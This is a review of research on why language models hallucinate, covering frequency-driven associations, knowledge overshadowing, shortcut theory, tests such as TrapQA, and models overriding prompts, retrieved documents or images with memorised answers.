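Training tends to make common associations accurate before rare ones. For a simplified transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models), Sun and colleagues prove a limit on how strongly the association between a subsequence and its next token can affect the parameters during training. The limit is proportional to how often the subsequence occurs, multiplied by the gap between the model's prediction and the true frequency of the next token. A common association can therefore have a higher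 limit than a rare one even when the model has almost nothing left to learn about it. For example, the limit for a subsequence that occurs in one training context in a thousand, with a prediction that is off by 0.01, is about 110 times higher than for one that occurs in one context in ten million, with a prediction that is off by 0.9.

### Finding the words that cause an error

To trace an error, one could delete words from the prompt and see whether the error goes away. But that only reveals what matters in one particular prompt. Sun and colleagues instead look for the part of a prompt that keeps producing the same error when everything around it changes. Their algorithm works as follows:

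1. Take the prompt and the false output, and make 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones, such as "Raymond" with "Robert" or "born" with "died".
2. Run the model on every variant and record whether the false output comes back.
3. Score each token of the original prompt by its association with the false output, and keep the best 20.
4. Extend each of these by one more token, score the new subsequences, keep the best 20 again, and repeat.

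The researchers tested the result by keeping only the half of the prompt to which they had traced the error and filling the rest with either random tokens or text written by language models. With Llama-70B, the same false output reappeared 46.5% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for the best of the standard methods that score words one by one. With Olmo-7B, the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%. The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because it searches for reproducible errors and the standard methods don't.

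In one case, GPT-4o was given the web address of a research paper and asked to summarise it. It instead summarised a much better-known paper, on the Adam training algorithm. The traced subsequence consisted of fragments of the address, including digits that stand for a date in 2014, the year the Adam paper came out. Those fragments still produced "Adam" when the rest of the prompt was gibberish or a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon.

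Olmo's training corpus, Dolma, is public, so for each traced pair of trigger and false output, Sun and colleagues could count the documents containing the trigger and calculate what share also contained the false output. This share correlated with how reliably the trigger reproduced the error (a coefficient of 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation). That is good evidence that the associations come from the training text, even though this version of Olmo had also been through post-training. But they didn't do a matching count for the right answers, so the result doesn't test the claim, in the version published at the NeurIPS conference, that errors arise when "more frequent but non-factual associations outweigh faithful ones".

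### Knowledge overshadowing

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two groups of true statements that share most of their words. Each statement in the popular group combines the shared words with distinctive words $x_a$ and has the answer $Y_a$. The less popular group has distinctive words $x_b$ and the answer $Y_b$. Knowledge overshadowing occurs when the model receives the shared words with $x_b$ but answers $Y_a$, as if it had ignored $x_b$. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un, because the association between the country and its leader overshadows the word "singer".

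They measure the effect by the relative hallucination rate:

$$R = \frac{P(Y_a\mid\text{shared words with }x_b)}{P(Y_a\mid\text{shared words with }x_a)}$$

$R$ is how often the model gives the popular answer when that answer is wrong, divided by how often the model gives it when it is right. If $R$ is 1, the distinctive words make no difference.

Zhang and colleagues then trained models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens, so that they could control every frequency. They varied three quantities:

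- $P$, the number of popular statements for each less popular one, ranged from 2 to 100.
- $L$, the length of the shared words and $x_b$ together divided by the length of $x_b$, ranged from 1 to 100. In the North Korea question it is 7, because "singer" is one word out of seven.
- $S$, the size of the model, ranged from 160 million to 13 billion parameters.

The relative hallucination rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each. For popularity, for example,

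$$R(P) = \alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c}$$

where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to the data. On this formula, going from 2:1 to 20:1 adds as much to the rate as going from 5:1 to 50:1. It can only hold over a limited range, because a logarithm grows without end and a probability can't exceed one.

The data sets paired each set of popular statements with a single less popular one. Errors rose as the number of popular statements grew. The increase must come from the added popular statements, because the less popular one stayed the same. This is the clearest evidence that frequent associations compete with rare ones instead of merely being easier to learn.

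The formula also predicted hallucination rates for models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences about invented events. In one training set, five events took place in Dubai and one in Istanbul, and the model tended to answer "Dubai" for all six. Across several tasks of this kind, the rates predicted from the random-token experiments had an average relative error of 8.0%, equivalent to predicting 54% when the actual rate is 50%.

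There is less evidence from natural pre-training text. Zhang and colleagues asked Olmo questions with two conditions and counted mentions in Dolma, its pre-training corpus. When asked for outstanding male nurses, Olmo listed mostly football players. The corpus had 112,177 mentions on the female side and 5,124 on the male side. When asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, Olmo named Albert Einstein. The counts were 11,365 for the affirmative form and 7,265 for the negated form. When asked for female AI scientists, Olmo included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men, but the corpus had no matching mentions of women, so this error looks more like missing knowledge than overshadowing.

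Zhang and colleagues tested a remedy for overshadowing. Their method hides one word of the prompt at a time. If the output probabilities hardly change, the model probably made little use of that word. The method then subtracts the log-probabilities without the word from those with it, which boosts the answers that depend on it. On the random-token data, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 21.6% to 49.5% without further training, so the model must already have had the information it needed for the answers that the method corrected.

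The finding on model size is the hardest to generalise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training data more efficiently and so merge rare statements into common ones. But Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found that larger models recall real facts better. They asked 38 models to list academic references on 24 topics and checked 8,913 of the replies. Accuracy rose along an S-shaped curve with the logarithms of model size and of the number of publications on the topic. These two quantities explained 60% of the variation among 16 models from four families. The models could list any references on a topic, so they probably listed easy ones. Even so, this is better evidence of how size affects real models than an experiment with random tokens.

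### Prompt, key, task, answer

The last two accounts, which rely on word associations, don't distinguish between overlooking part of a prompt and retrieving the wrong fact about it. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, separate these errors with a four-step model. A prompt $z$ contains keys $k$, features that indicate what the prompt is about. A key calls up a task $t$, such as a relation to look up, and the task yields an answer $y$.

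Hu and colleagues illustrate task-retrieval bias with a question that gives Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as possible answers and describes a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". The description rules out Einstein. But text about special relativity is overwhelmingly about Einstein, so the model may retrieve the usual relation, ignore the "not", and answer "Einstein". In key-selection bias, the model instead starts from the wrong feature of the prompt.

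A model need not commit to one key and one task. It spreads its probability over the possible pairs, and the probability of an answer is the weighted sum

$$P(y\mid z) = \sum_{k,t} P(k,t\mid z)\,P(y\mid z;k,t)$$

The weight $P(k,t\mid z)$ is the posterior, the probability of a key-task pair after the model has read the prompt. The prior, $\pi(k,t) = \pi(k)\,\pi(t\mid k)$, is the pair's probability before the model reads the prompt. It equals the frequency of the key in pre-training text multiplied by the share of the key's occurrences that go with the task.

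Now take a correct path $(k^*,t^*)$ that leads to the answer $y^*$, and a shortcut $(k_s,t_s)$ that leads to $y_s$. The dominance theorem states that

$$\frac{P(y_s\mid z)}{P(y^*\mid z)} \gtrsim \frac{c_s}{c^*}\times\frac{\pi(k_s,t_s)}{\pi(k^*,t^*)} \gtrsim 1$$

where $c_s$ is the probability of the wrong answer if the model follows the shortcut, $c^*$ is the probability of the right answer if it follows the correct path, and $\gtrsim$ means "at least roughly". In words, if the shortcut was more frequent in pre-training, the model will prefer the wrong answer.

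The theorem assumes that only the two candidate keys and the two candidate tasks matter, and that the prompt does not change the balance between the candidates. It also assumes that each path leads almost only to its own answer, and that the shortcut gives its answer at least as high a probability as the correct path gives its own. The result depends mostly on the assumption about the prompt. A shortcut is by definition the more frequent path, so if nothing in the prompt can shift the balance, the shortcut must be the more likely one. The proof also drops a ratio of normalising constants because it is bounded, but a bounded ratio can still be far from one, so the odds are only approximate.

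### When odds of 20:1 meet evidence of 5:1

Suppose the shortcut key is four times as frequent as the correct key, and the shortcut task makes up five times as large a share of its key's occurrences as the correct task does of its own. The prior odds are then $4 \times 5 = 20$ to 1 for the shortcut. Suppose also that the prompt contains a fact that favours the correct answer by 5 to 1, and that both paths are equally confident in their answers.

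Under the theorem's assumptions, the fact leaves the odds at 20:1, and the model has a 95% chance of giving the wrong answer. If the model followed Bayes' rule, it would divide 20 by 5 to get odds of 4:1, or an 80% chance of being wrong. As with "jelly" and "honey", the prior can outweigh the evidence even when the model uses all of it. The right answer would become the more likely one only if the evidence favored it by more than 20:1.

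An appendix to the paper has a weaker version of the theorem that allows for this. There the prompt can multiply or divide the weight of any path by up to a factor $B$. At worst for the shortcut, its weight falls by $B$ and the correct path's weight rises by $B$, so that

$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut paths}\mid z)}{P(\text{correct paths}\mid z)} \geq \frac{1}{B^2}\cdot\frac{\text{prior of shortcut paths}}{\text{prior of correct paths}}$$

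The shortcut is sure to dominate if the prior favors it by more than $B^2$ to 1. For example, if the evidence favors the right answer by at most 5:1, then $B^2 = 5$ ($B \approx 2.2$), and a prior of 20:1 for the shortcut still leaves it ahead by at least 4:1. With a prior of only 4:1, the shortcut would not be sure to dominate, because evidence at the full 5:1 would make the right answer slightly more likely.

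Hu and colleagues say that the stronger assumption suits candidates that rarely occur together in training text. If the model has often seen them together, it may have learned which one matters in which context. The researchers don't measure how often either situation arises. The weaker assumption is more believable, but one can use it to predict an error only if one knows both the prior odds and the strength of the evidence.

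### Scientist QA

Hu and colleagues tested their account with two sets of questions called TrapQA. For the larger set, Scientist QA, they collected profiles of 9,090 scientists from Wikipedia and selected pairs with very similar careers. For each pair, Google's model Gemini wrote a description that fits both scientists, then added one fact that rules out one of them. After filtering, 2,925 questions remained.

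One question describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Josiah Willard Gibbs Lecture, became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society and never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The choices are Edward Witten and Albert Einstein, and the correct answer is Witten. In the names-only condition, the model receives only the question and the two names. In the other condition, it also receives both scientists' profiles.

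Each question comes with two yes/no probes about the deciding fact. In this example, they are "Did Albert Einstein receive the Nobel Prize in Physics?" and the same question about Witten. The model answers each probe in a separate conversation. If it gets both right but still picks Einstein on the original question, it seems to have had the facts it needed but failed to use them.

Four models took the test, each in two settings that differ in how much they reason before answering. None had access to web search.

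| Model and setting | Errors, names only | Errors, profiles supplied | Errors when both probes were right | Share of names-only errors with both probes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.90% | 0.17% | 18.99% | 60.66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.22% | 0% | 2.62% | 36.26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, non-reasoning | 37.23% | 3.38% | 34.46% | 55.10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.56% | 0% | 6.04% | 45.31% |
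| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.50% | 0% | 2.01% | 78.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.15% | 0% | 2.59% | 80.43% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.76% | 0% | 7.91% | 57.56% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.26% | 0% | 6.25% | 53.00% |

When the models were given only the scientists' names, error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%. When they were given profiles, no error rate exceeded 3.38%, and six of the eight were zero, so the models could compare two scientists when they had the facts. More reasoning greatly helped Claude and DeepSeek, barely helped GPT-5.2 and did not help Gemini. Gemini's error rates may be low partly because it helped write the questions.

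These results also count against the assumption that the prompt can't change a model's preference between two candidates. A model that ignored the deciding fact would be right only about half the time if that fact were equally likely to rule out either scientist. Every model did better than that, and adding the profiles to the prompt removed nearly all the remaining errors. The assumption could hold only for the minority of questions that a model gets wrong.

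Between 36% and 80% of the names-only errors occurred on questions where the model had answered both probes correctly. At most 5.5% occurred where it had answered both incorrectly. But a model can get a yes/no question right by luck. GPT-5.2 in its high setting got exactly one probe right on 362 questions and chose the wrong scientist in 133 of them. If it knew one fact and guessed the other in all these cases, about as many guesses would have been right, and those questions would count as having both probes correct. Lucky guesses could then account for about 133 of its 159 errors on questions with both probes correct. For Gemini in its low setting, the same calculation gives 16 out of 57. This is a worst case, because a wrong probe answer may reflect a firm false belief rather than a guess. Still, the evidence of unused knowledge is stronger for Gemini than for GPT-5.2, and repeating each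 probe several times would make that evidence more reliable.

When a model got only one of the two probes right, it made more errors if it missed the fact that ruled out the wrong scientist than if it missed the fact about the right one. This held in all eight settings. For GPT-5.2 in its high setting, the error rates were 46% and 32%, respectively. The difference fits the idea that a tempting candidate remains a possible answer until something rules it out.

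All eight settings failed the same ten questions, far more than would be expected if their errors were independent. One of these questions requires the model to distinguish the chemists Jennifer Doudna and Frances Arnold by an award. The overlap suggests a common cause, possibly similar training text, but a flaw in a question or its answer key would have the same effect.

### Errors with everyday constraints

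The other part of TrapQA has 500 everyday questions with two options each. Hu and colleagues started from a large survey of word associations and used GPT to write situations in which the obvious association leads to the wrong action. In one, payroll will scan a toll receipt, but the toll agency requires the original for a refund. The user asks what to submit to payroll. The right answer is a copy, but one of the models chose the original.

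Gemini got 3.6% of these questions wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek's non-reasoning model 36.4%. For 211 questions, at least one of the four models answered incorrectly. The prompt states or implies everything needed to answer, so missing knowledge probably doesn't explain most of these errors. However, the survey measured people's associations, which may differ from those in a model's training text.

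### Fame and frequency

Hu and colleagues scored each scientist's fame by the length of their Wikipedia page, its number of views and its number of external links. All eight settings had lower error rates when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, which was the case in 61.3% of the questions. The rate was 8.2% on those questions against 13.5% on the rest for GPT-5.2 in its high setting, and 17.4% against 34.2% for Claude in its low setting. This is the opposite of what one might expect if frequent associations simply made a model prefer the more famous scientist. Questions with at least one scientist in the top 1% for fame were also easier than the others in every setting.

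This rules out a simple preference for famous names. It makes sense if models know more about famous people and so can reject them more easily. It also agrees with Cheang and colleagues' finding that models made fewer errors overall about popular subjects, even though more of those errors came from association.

The key–task model does not easily explain this result. In the version behind the dominance theorem, the two candidates are themselves the keys, so a famous scientist should have a higher $\pi(k)$ and be a stronger shortcut. The model fits the results only if the other factor, $\pi(t\mid k)$, more than offsets this. Hu and colleagues therefore conclude that the shortcut is an association between a particular person and a particular award, institution or role. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the failure of the fame explanation and did not measure the association.

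The researchers acknowledge that they could not see the training data of the models they tested. They did not measure the relevant frequencies or observe the posterior, and they don't claim that unequal frequency is the only cause of the errors. Their experiments show that models sometimes fail to use facts they can state, but don't show that more frequent associations cause these failures.

A stronger test would use a model with a public corpus, such as Olmo, and count how often each scientist appears with each award or university in that corpus. Even those counts would not fully determine the prior. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracked how models acquire facts from inspectable pre-training text, found that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns or forgets. When a fact first appears in training and the different ways the text refers to the people and places involved may also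 matter.

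## When memory overrides the text or image in the prompt

In Scientist QA, models made almost no mistakes once the scientists' profiles were in the prompt. In other cases, a model may give the answer its training favours even when the prompt contains the sentence, definition or picture that determines the correct one.

### Two biases in textual inference

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) studied this failure in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, using pairs of short statements, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is. For example, "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", but the reverse doesn't hold, because a company can own another without having bought it. Only the relation between the two statements matters, so a model should give the same answer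 whether or not the statements are true.

Attestation bias is a model's tendency to accept a hypothesis because it was probably in the training text. "Geysers are common to New Zealand" entails "Geysers are found in New Zealand", and a model could get this right just because the second sentence is familiar. The same bias would give the wrong answer for "Google owns YouTube, so Google bought YouTube", where the conclusion is familiar but doesn't follow.

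Relative-frequency bias is a model's tendency to judge that a premise entails a hypothesis when the premise uses rarer wording. For example, "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol", and "consists chiefly of" is rarer than "contains". Word frequency has no direct connection with meaning, but relying on it often works because specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and a specific statement often entails a general one, as "sprint" entails "run".

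McKenna and colleagues tested two base models, LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B, and a post-trained version of GPT-3.5. Their main test set, Levy/Holt, has 1,784 pairs in which both statements mention the same two things. Half the pairs are entailments. Each prompt began with four solved examples, because the models performed close to chance without them.

### Random premises and substituted names

If the true entailments in a test set happen to have familiar conclusions, a model that accepts those conclusions may just be giving the right answers. To rule this out, McKenna and colleagues replaced the verb phrase of each premise with a random one. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. The conclusion is as familiar as before, so a model that still accepts it is probably relying on memory. A manual check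 found that 9.6% of the new pairs were still entailments.

In a separate prompt, the researchers asked each model whether the hypothesis alone was true, false or unknown, and used the answer as a sign of whether the training text attested it. With random premises, GPT-3.5 accepted 41.3% of the pairs with an attested hypothesis and 18.8% of the rest:

$$\frac{P(\text{accepts}\mid\text{attested})}{P(\text{accepts}\mid\text{not attested})} = \frac{41.3\%}{18.8\%} \approx 2.2$$

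The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true lowered its two rates to 39.0% and 17.6% but left the ratio unchanged.

The second control kept the verbs and changed the names. An entailment such as "India exports tons of rice, so India exports rice" holds for any exporter and any product. The table gives recall, the percentage of true entailments that each model accepted.

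| Names in the pair | Example of a premise | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | India exports tons of rice | 68.4 | 92.3 | 76.2 |
| Generic | location X exports tons of food Y | 66.9 | 75.7 | 50.8 |
| Rare | Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies | 63.8 | 66.5 | 58.7 |
| Common | Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith | 53.7 | 55.3 | 52.4 |

Every substitution lowered recall, and common names lowered it more than rare ones in all three models. McKenna and colleagues conclude that models use names to retrieve memorised statements, and that the more a model's training data covers something, the worse the model is at drawing new inferences about it. The results for generic names are harder to interpret, because "location X" is an odd phrase that may have lowered recall for other reasons. That could explain why PaLM did worse with generic names than with real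 ones.

The test for relative-frequency bias used premise-hypothesis pairs with random premises and generic names, so that models couldn't rely on memories of particular people and places. LLaMA was 1.6 times as likely to accept a false entailment when the premise had rarer wording than the hypothesis, GPT-3.5 was 1.8 times as likely, and PaLM was 2.0 times as likely.

Both biases can make a model look better than it is. McKenna and colleagues split the original Levy/Holt pairs into those where a bias points to the right answer and those where it points to the wrong one. They scored each group on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect discrimination).

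| Model | Attestation points to right answer | Attestation points to wrong answer | Frequency points to right answer | Frequency points to wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 42.1 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 53.5 | 43.2 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 63.3 | 53.0 |

LLaMA and GPT-3.5 did little better than guessing when attestation was misleading. Frequency had a much smaller effect. On RTE-1, an older test with more varied sentences, PaLM lost only 3.7 points when attestation was misleading, so the size of the attestation effect depends on the test material.

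Generic names reduced the attestation gap on Levy/Holt from 57 points to 18 for LLaMA and from 74 to 48 for GPT-3.5. But they widened the average frequency gap from 10 points to 16, perhaps because the models then had little information besides the verbs. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) takes the opposite approach by having the model generate factually true alternatives to a pair and using the model's answers to them as extra evidence about the original.

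### What the two measures can miss

McKenna and colleagues could not search the training text, so both of their measures are indirect. A model may call a statement true because it is plausible, even if it never appeared in training, or fail to recognise one that did. The wording of a question could also affect a model's answers in both tasks and make them agree for reasons unrelated to memory. To check whether quirks of a single model explained the gaps, the researchers also defined attestation by a majority vote of all three models, and the gaps remained between 47 and 59 points. This makes such quirks an unlikely explanation, but three models can still agree that an unseen statement is plausible.

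The researchers estimated frequency from Google N-grams, which counts phrases in books, and averaged the years from 1950 to 2019. Web pages and forum posts use words in different proportions than books do. The researchers also set aside the third of the pairs with the most similar frequencies. They call the frequency estimate crude and suggest that this may be one reason the frequency effect looks smaller.

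These problems make it uncertain how much of the effect comes from memory of particular sentences. Post-training still can't be the only cause of the two biases, because two base models showed both.

### Definitions that a model sets aside

A prompt can also give a familiar symbol a new meaning. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, tested this with digital logic, where AB normally means "A and B", A + B means "A or B" and A′ means "not A". One of their prompts defines AB as A + B and asks for the simplest form of AB + A′B. Under that definition, the expression becomes

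$$(A + B) + (A' + B) = 1$$

because either A or A′ is always true. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both answered B, which is correct only under the usual meaning of AB.

Claude Haiku 4.5 followed that definition but rejected another, in which a NAND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. A standard NAND gate outputs 0 in that case, and Claude used the standard gate. Thota and colleagues use the term "semantic override" both for openly rejecting a definition and for silently replacing it. Silent replacement is more serious because users can correct a rejection they read in the response, but may not notice that the model has used a different definition.

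The test had only 30 prompts, and the scores imply that seven involved redefinitions. Claude and ChatGPT each failed one of the seven, and Gemini failed two. These failures show that the error still occurs in elementary problems, but the sample is too small to estimate how often. The results also don't support the researchers' claim that redefinitions were the hardest category for every model, since ChatGPT scored slightly lower on ambiguous hardware questions.

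A small change can undo the effect of a definition that a model otherwise follows. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse", and then had it complete a sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray". Across 870 pairings of 30 words, the instruction raised the average probability of the redefined word (here "letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual word (here "mouse") from 18% to 2%.

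Adding one ordinary sentence after the instruction, such as "The mouse eats crumbs", made the usual word the more likely completion again. Such sentences had little effect without a redefinition. An instruction to read "letter" as "mouse" doesn't forbid the word "mouse", so both completions are compatible with it. The reversal is therefore better evidence that the new association is fragile than that the model failed to follow the instruction.

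Longer reasoning may help models follow redefinitions. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) includes an older set of tasks, one of which redefines symbols (for example, π = 462). Longer reasoning mostly improved accuracy on that set or left it unchanged.

### Documents that contradict memory

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. When a fact has changed since training, this helps only if the model uses the documents. Researchers test whether it does by supplying a document that contradicts what the model learned.

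*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) points out that early results seemed to conflict. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept their trained answers about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models adopted the document's answer about 96% of the time. Longpre's group had swapped a name in an existing passage, so the rest of the text still pointed to the original answer. Xie's group used fluent passages that supported the false answer throughout.

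Jeripity Venkata tested five newer models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works, and divided them into three groups by Wikipedia page views. In one condition, a single false sentence came before the question. In another, the model first answered from memory and then received the false sentence as a "new source" that disagreed. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, the model was told to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer.

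| Model | False sentence alone, famous subjects | After own answer, obscure subjects | After own answer, famous subjects | Told to use own knowledge, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

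When the context was a single false sentence, only Llama often kept its trained answer. Models relied more on memory after stating their own answer, especially for famous subjects. Instructions had the largest effect. When the prompt said to answer only from the document, every model gave the document's answer every time.

Without the document, the models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly, so in many of these cases they had no correct answer for it to override. But even when a single message reminded three of the models, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, of their earlier correct answer and then gave them the false sentence, they adopted the false answer 93–98% of the time.

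Older models followed documents less reliably. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) lists scores on FaithEval, a test that includes questions about passages that contradict known facts. GPT-4o gave the passage's answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 75.7% for the much smaller Phi-3-mini. One explanation is that larger models have more knowledge that can conflict with the passage.

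Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found the same pattern among 31 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. They told each model, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then asked it for the capital of Poland. Across six kinds of fact, larger models gave the memorised answer more often (a rank correlation of 0.53, where 1 would mean that ranking the models by size and by reliance on memory gave the same order). This is partly because small models know less. Some couldn't name the author of any book in the test, so they had no memorised answer to give. The results for capitals and official languages are more informative, because all but the smallest models knew at least 85% of those.

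Fouilhé and colleagues also checked whether models rely more on memory for countries that people write about more often. Seventeen of the 31 models did, but the largest, Qwen3-32B, did not. Most of the training corpora are private, so the study estimated frequency from a general word list, and the exception could come from that measure. Another possible explanation is that a model trained on enough text learns even rare facts well.

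The prompt's wording could matter more than size or frequency. Replacing a plain question with an opening such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the rate at which Qwen3-14B gave the memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points. A coherent passage of about 120 tokens supporting the false claim made all 31 models more likely to give the false answer. An irrelevant paragraph about plant cells raised Pythia-2.8B's rate of false answers from 29% to 93%, but lowered the rate by up to 39 points in some other models. A single prompt template is therefore a poor measure of how much a model relies on memory in general.

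Findings also conflict on which facts a model is most likely to keep from memory when a document contradicts them. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are least likely to follow a document on facts that change over time or are disputed, and that these traits predict the model's behaviour better than a fact's popularity does. Jeripity Venkata found the opposite, that popularity mattered but the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry did not. The questions in that experiment were mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film, so both results may be right.

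When a passage agrees with what a model learned in training, it can be hard to tell whether a correct answer came from the passage or from memory. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) addresses this with a test set called PFaithBench, which pairs each question with two versions of a passage. One version contains the answer, and the other is almost the same but has the key information removed or made vague. If a model gives the same answer to both, it may not have needed the passage. Some of the passages contradict real-world facts, which makes answers from memory easier to recognise.

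### When the document is wrong

Following the document is the right policy for a summary of a contract, but not for a medical question when the search has found a bad web page. *HealthContradict* (2025), a test with contradictory health documents, measures the two opposite errors separately. Over-reliance on memory is

$$\frac{\text{questions wrong both without a document and with a correct one}}{\text{questions wrong without a document}}$$

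The other error, vulnerability to misleading context, is the share of the model's correct answers from memory that become wrong after it reads a false document. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly from memory. If it still gets 10 of the other 40 wrong after reading correct documents, its over-reliance is 25%. If it gets 45 of the 60 wrong after reading false documents, its vulnerability is 75%. A model that always repeated the document would score 0% on over-reliance and 100% on vulnerability.

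*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) uses a similar measure, the share of questions answered correctly from memory that a model no longer answers correctly when it receives retrieved text. The paper applies it to accurate documents as well as misleading ones, since even accurate ones can distract a model from a correct answer.

Small models seem especially vulnerable to misleading passages. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models from the Qwen, Phi and Llama families gave 2,350 answers to questions that came with such a passage. They repeated the planted falsehood in 59.6% of answers, made some other error in 36.2%, and were right in only 4.3%. Given a correct passage, they had answered between 53% and 73% of the same questions correctly. This shows that they could do the task, but not that they knew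 the answers from memory, so the 4.3% doesn't measure how often models stick to a correct memory when a passage contradicts it.

Larger models make this error too. Jeripity Venkata cites a result from *Task Matters* (2025) in which GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of questions correctly when the task called for its own knowledge, but only 33.7% when the prompt also contained a plausible document that contradicted that knowledge. *Task Matters* concludes that such conflicts do little harm in tasks that require hardly any of the model's knowledge and much more in tasks that depend on it. It also warns against using language models to grade these tests, because the grader's memory can bias its judgement.

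This makes some remedies risky. According to *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), fine-tuning a model on answers it already knows strengthens its reliance on memory, while training it on passages that contradict its knowledge shifts it towards the document. The second kind of training should reduce over-reliance on memory, but a model that learns to trust every passage will also trust false ones. An instruction about which source to use is easier to reverse than training. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, it worked well for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but much less well for DeepSeek and Llama.

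### Five-legged dogs and red tigers

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can answer from memory instead of from the picture. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang et al., 2025) tested five of these models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4.1, on pictures of familiar subjects with a small change, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but their average counting accuracy on the altered ones was 17.05%. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was about 1% on birds and 2.5% on mammals.

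The models gave the usual number in 75.7% of their answers, which poor visual perception alone wouldn't produce. Removing the background of the altered images raised accuracy by 21 points, and printing the subject's name on the image lowered it by 2 to 6 points. Both results suggest that recognising the subject leads the models to give the usual answer. However, the models also failed on newly invented grids in which one cell broke the pattern. They couldn't have learned from training text what that cell should contain, so the misleading expectation came from the rest of the image.

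Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, asked whether such models cannot see the change or see it but fail to use it. They tested newer open models on 650 ordinary images and 510 altered ones, including animals with unusual numbers of legs or the wrong colour and traffic signs in the wrong shape. Some prompts contained only the question, while others began with worked examples, each with an image, a question and the correct answer. Where possible, about half of the examples showed altered images.

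Sixteen examples raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B by 27.2 points on altered images and by 2.9 points on ordinary ones. Qwen3-VL 32B improved from 70.0% to 96.7% at naming the colour of altered animals, and Gemma-4 31B improved from 21.3% to 70.1% at counting their legs. The examples did not change the models' parameters, so the models must already have had much of the ability they needed.

A simpler explanation is that the examples taught the models to expect odd pictures. In keeping with this, Qwen3-VL 32B became 7 points less accurate at counting the legs of ordinary animals. Wang and colleagues ran several controls with that model on a mixture of ordinary and altered animals:

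| Prompt or intervention | Accuracy at counting legs |
|---|---|
| No examples | 32.1% |
| 16 examples of counting animals' legs | 54.4% |
| 16 examples of counting plain shapes | 43.5% |
| 16 examples of naming animals' colours | 34.6% |
| 16 examples with blank images | 28.4% |
| No examples, animal-identity tokens blocked | 46.3% |
| No examples, random image tokens blocked | 28.2% |

Examples with plain shapes contain no odd animals, yet they produced about half of the gain, which is evidence that the simpler explanation is incomplete. For the last two rows, the researchers used a method that labels the model's internal representations of parts of an image with approximate words. Blocking the parts labelled with the animal's identity (for example, "peacock") improved the count, while blocking the same number of random parts made it worse. This is the most direct evidence that recognising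 the animal caused some of the errors.

Vo and colleagues found little benefit from worked examples, which Wang and colleagues attribute to using too few examples, with answers that varied too little. Adding more examples with more varied answers helped small models much less than large ones, and 16 or 32 images can take up more than 100,000 tokens. Extra reasoning brought no consistent gain in the newer experiments. In Vo and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose to about 40% as the models reasoned for longer, then fell.

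Worked examples also did not reliably help models count 8 to 16 plain shapes. Such shapes have no familiar count that could override the image, so the models' difficulty is with counting itself.

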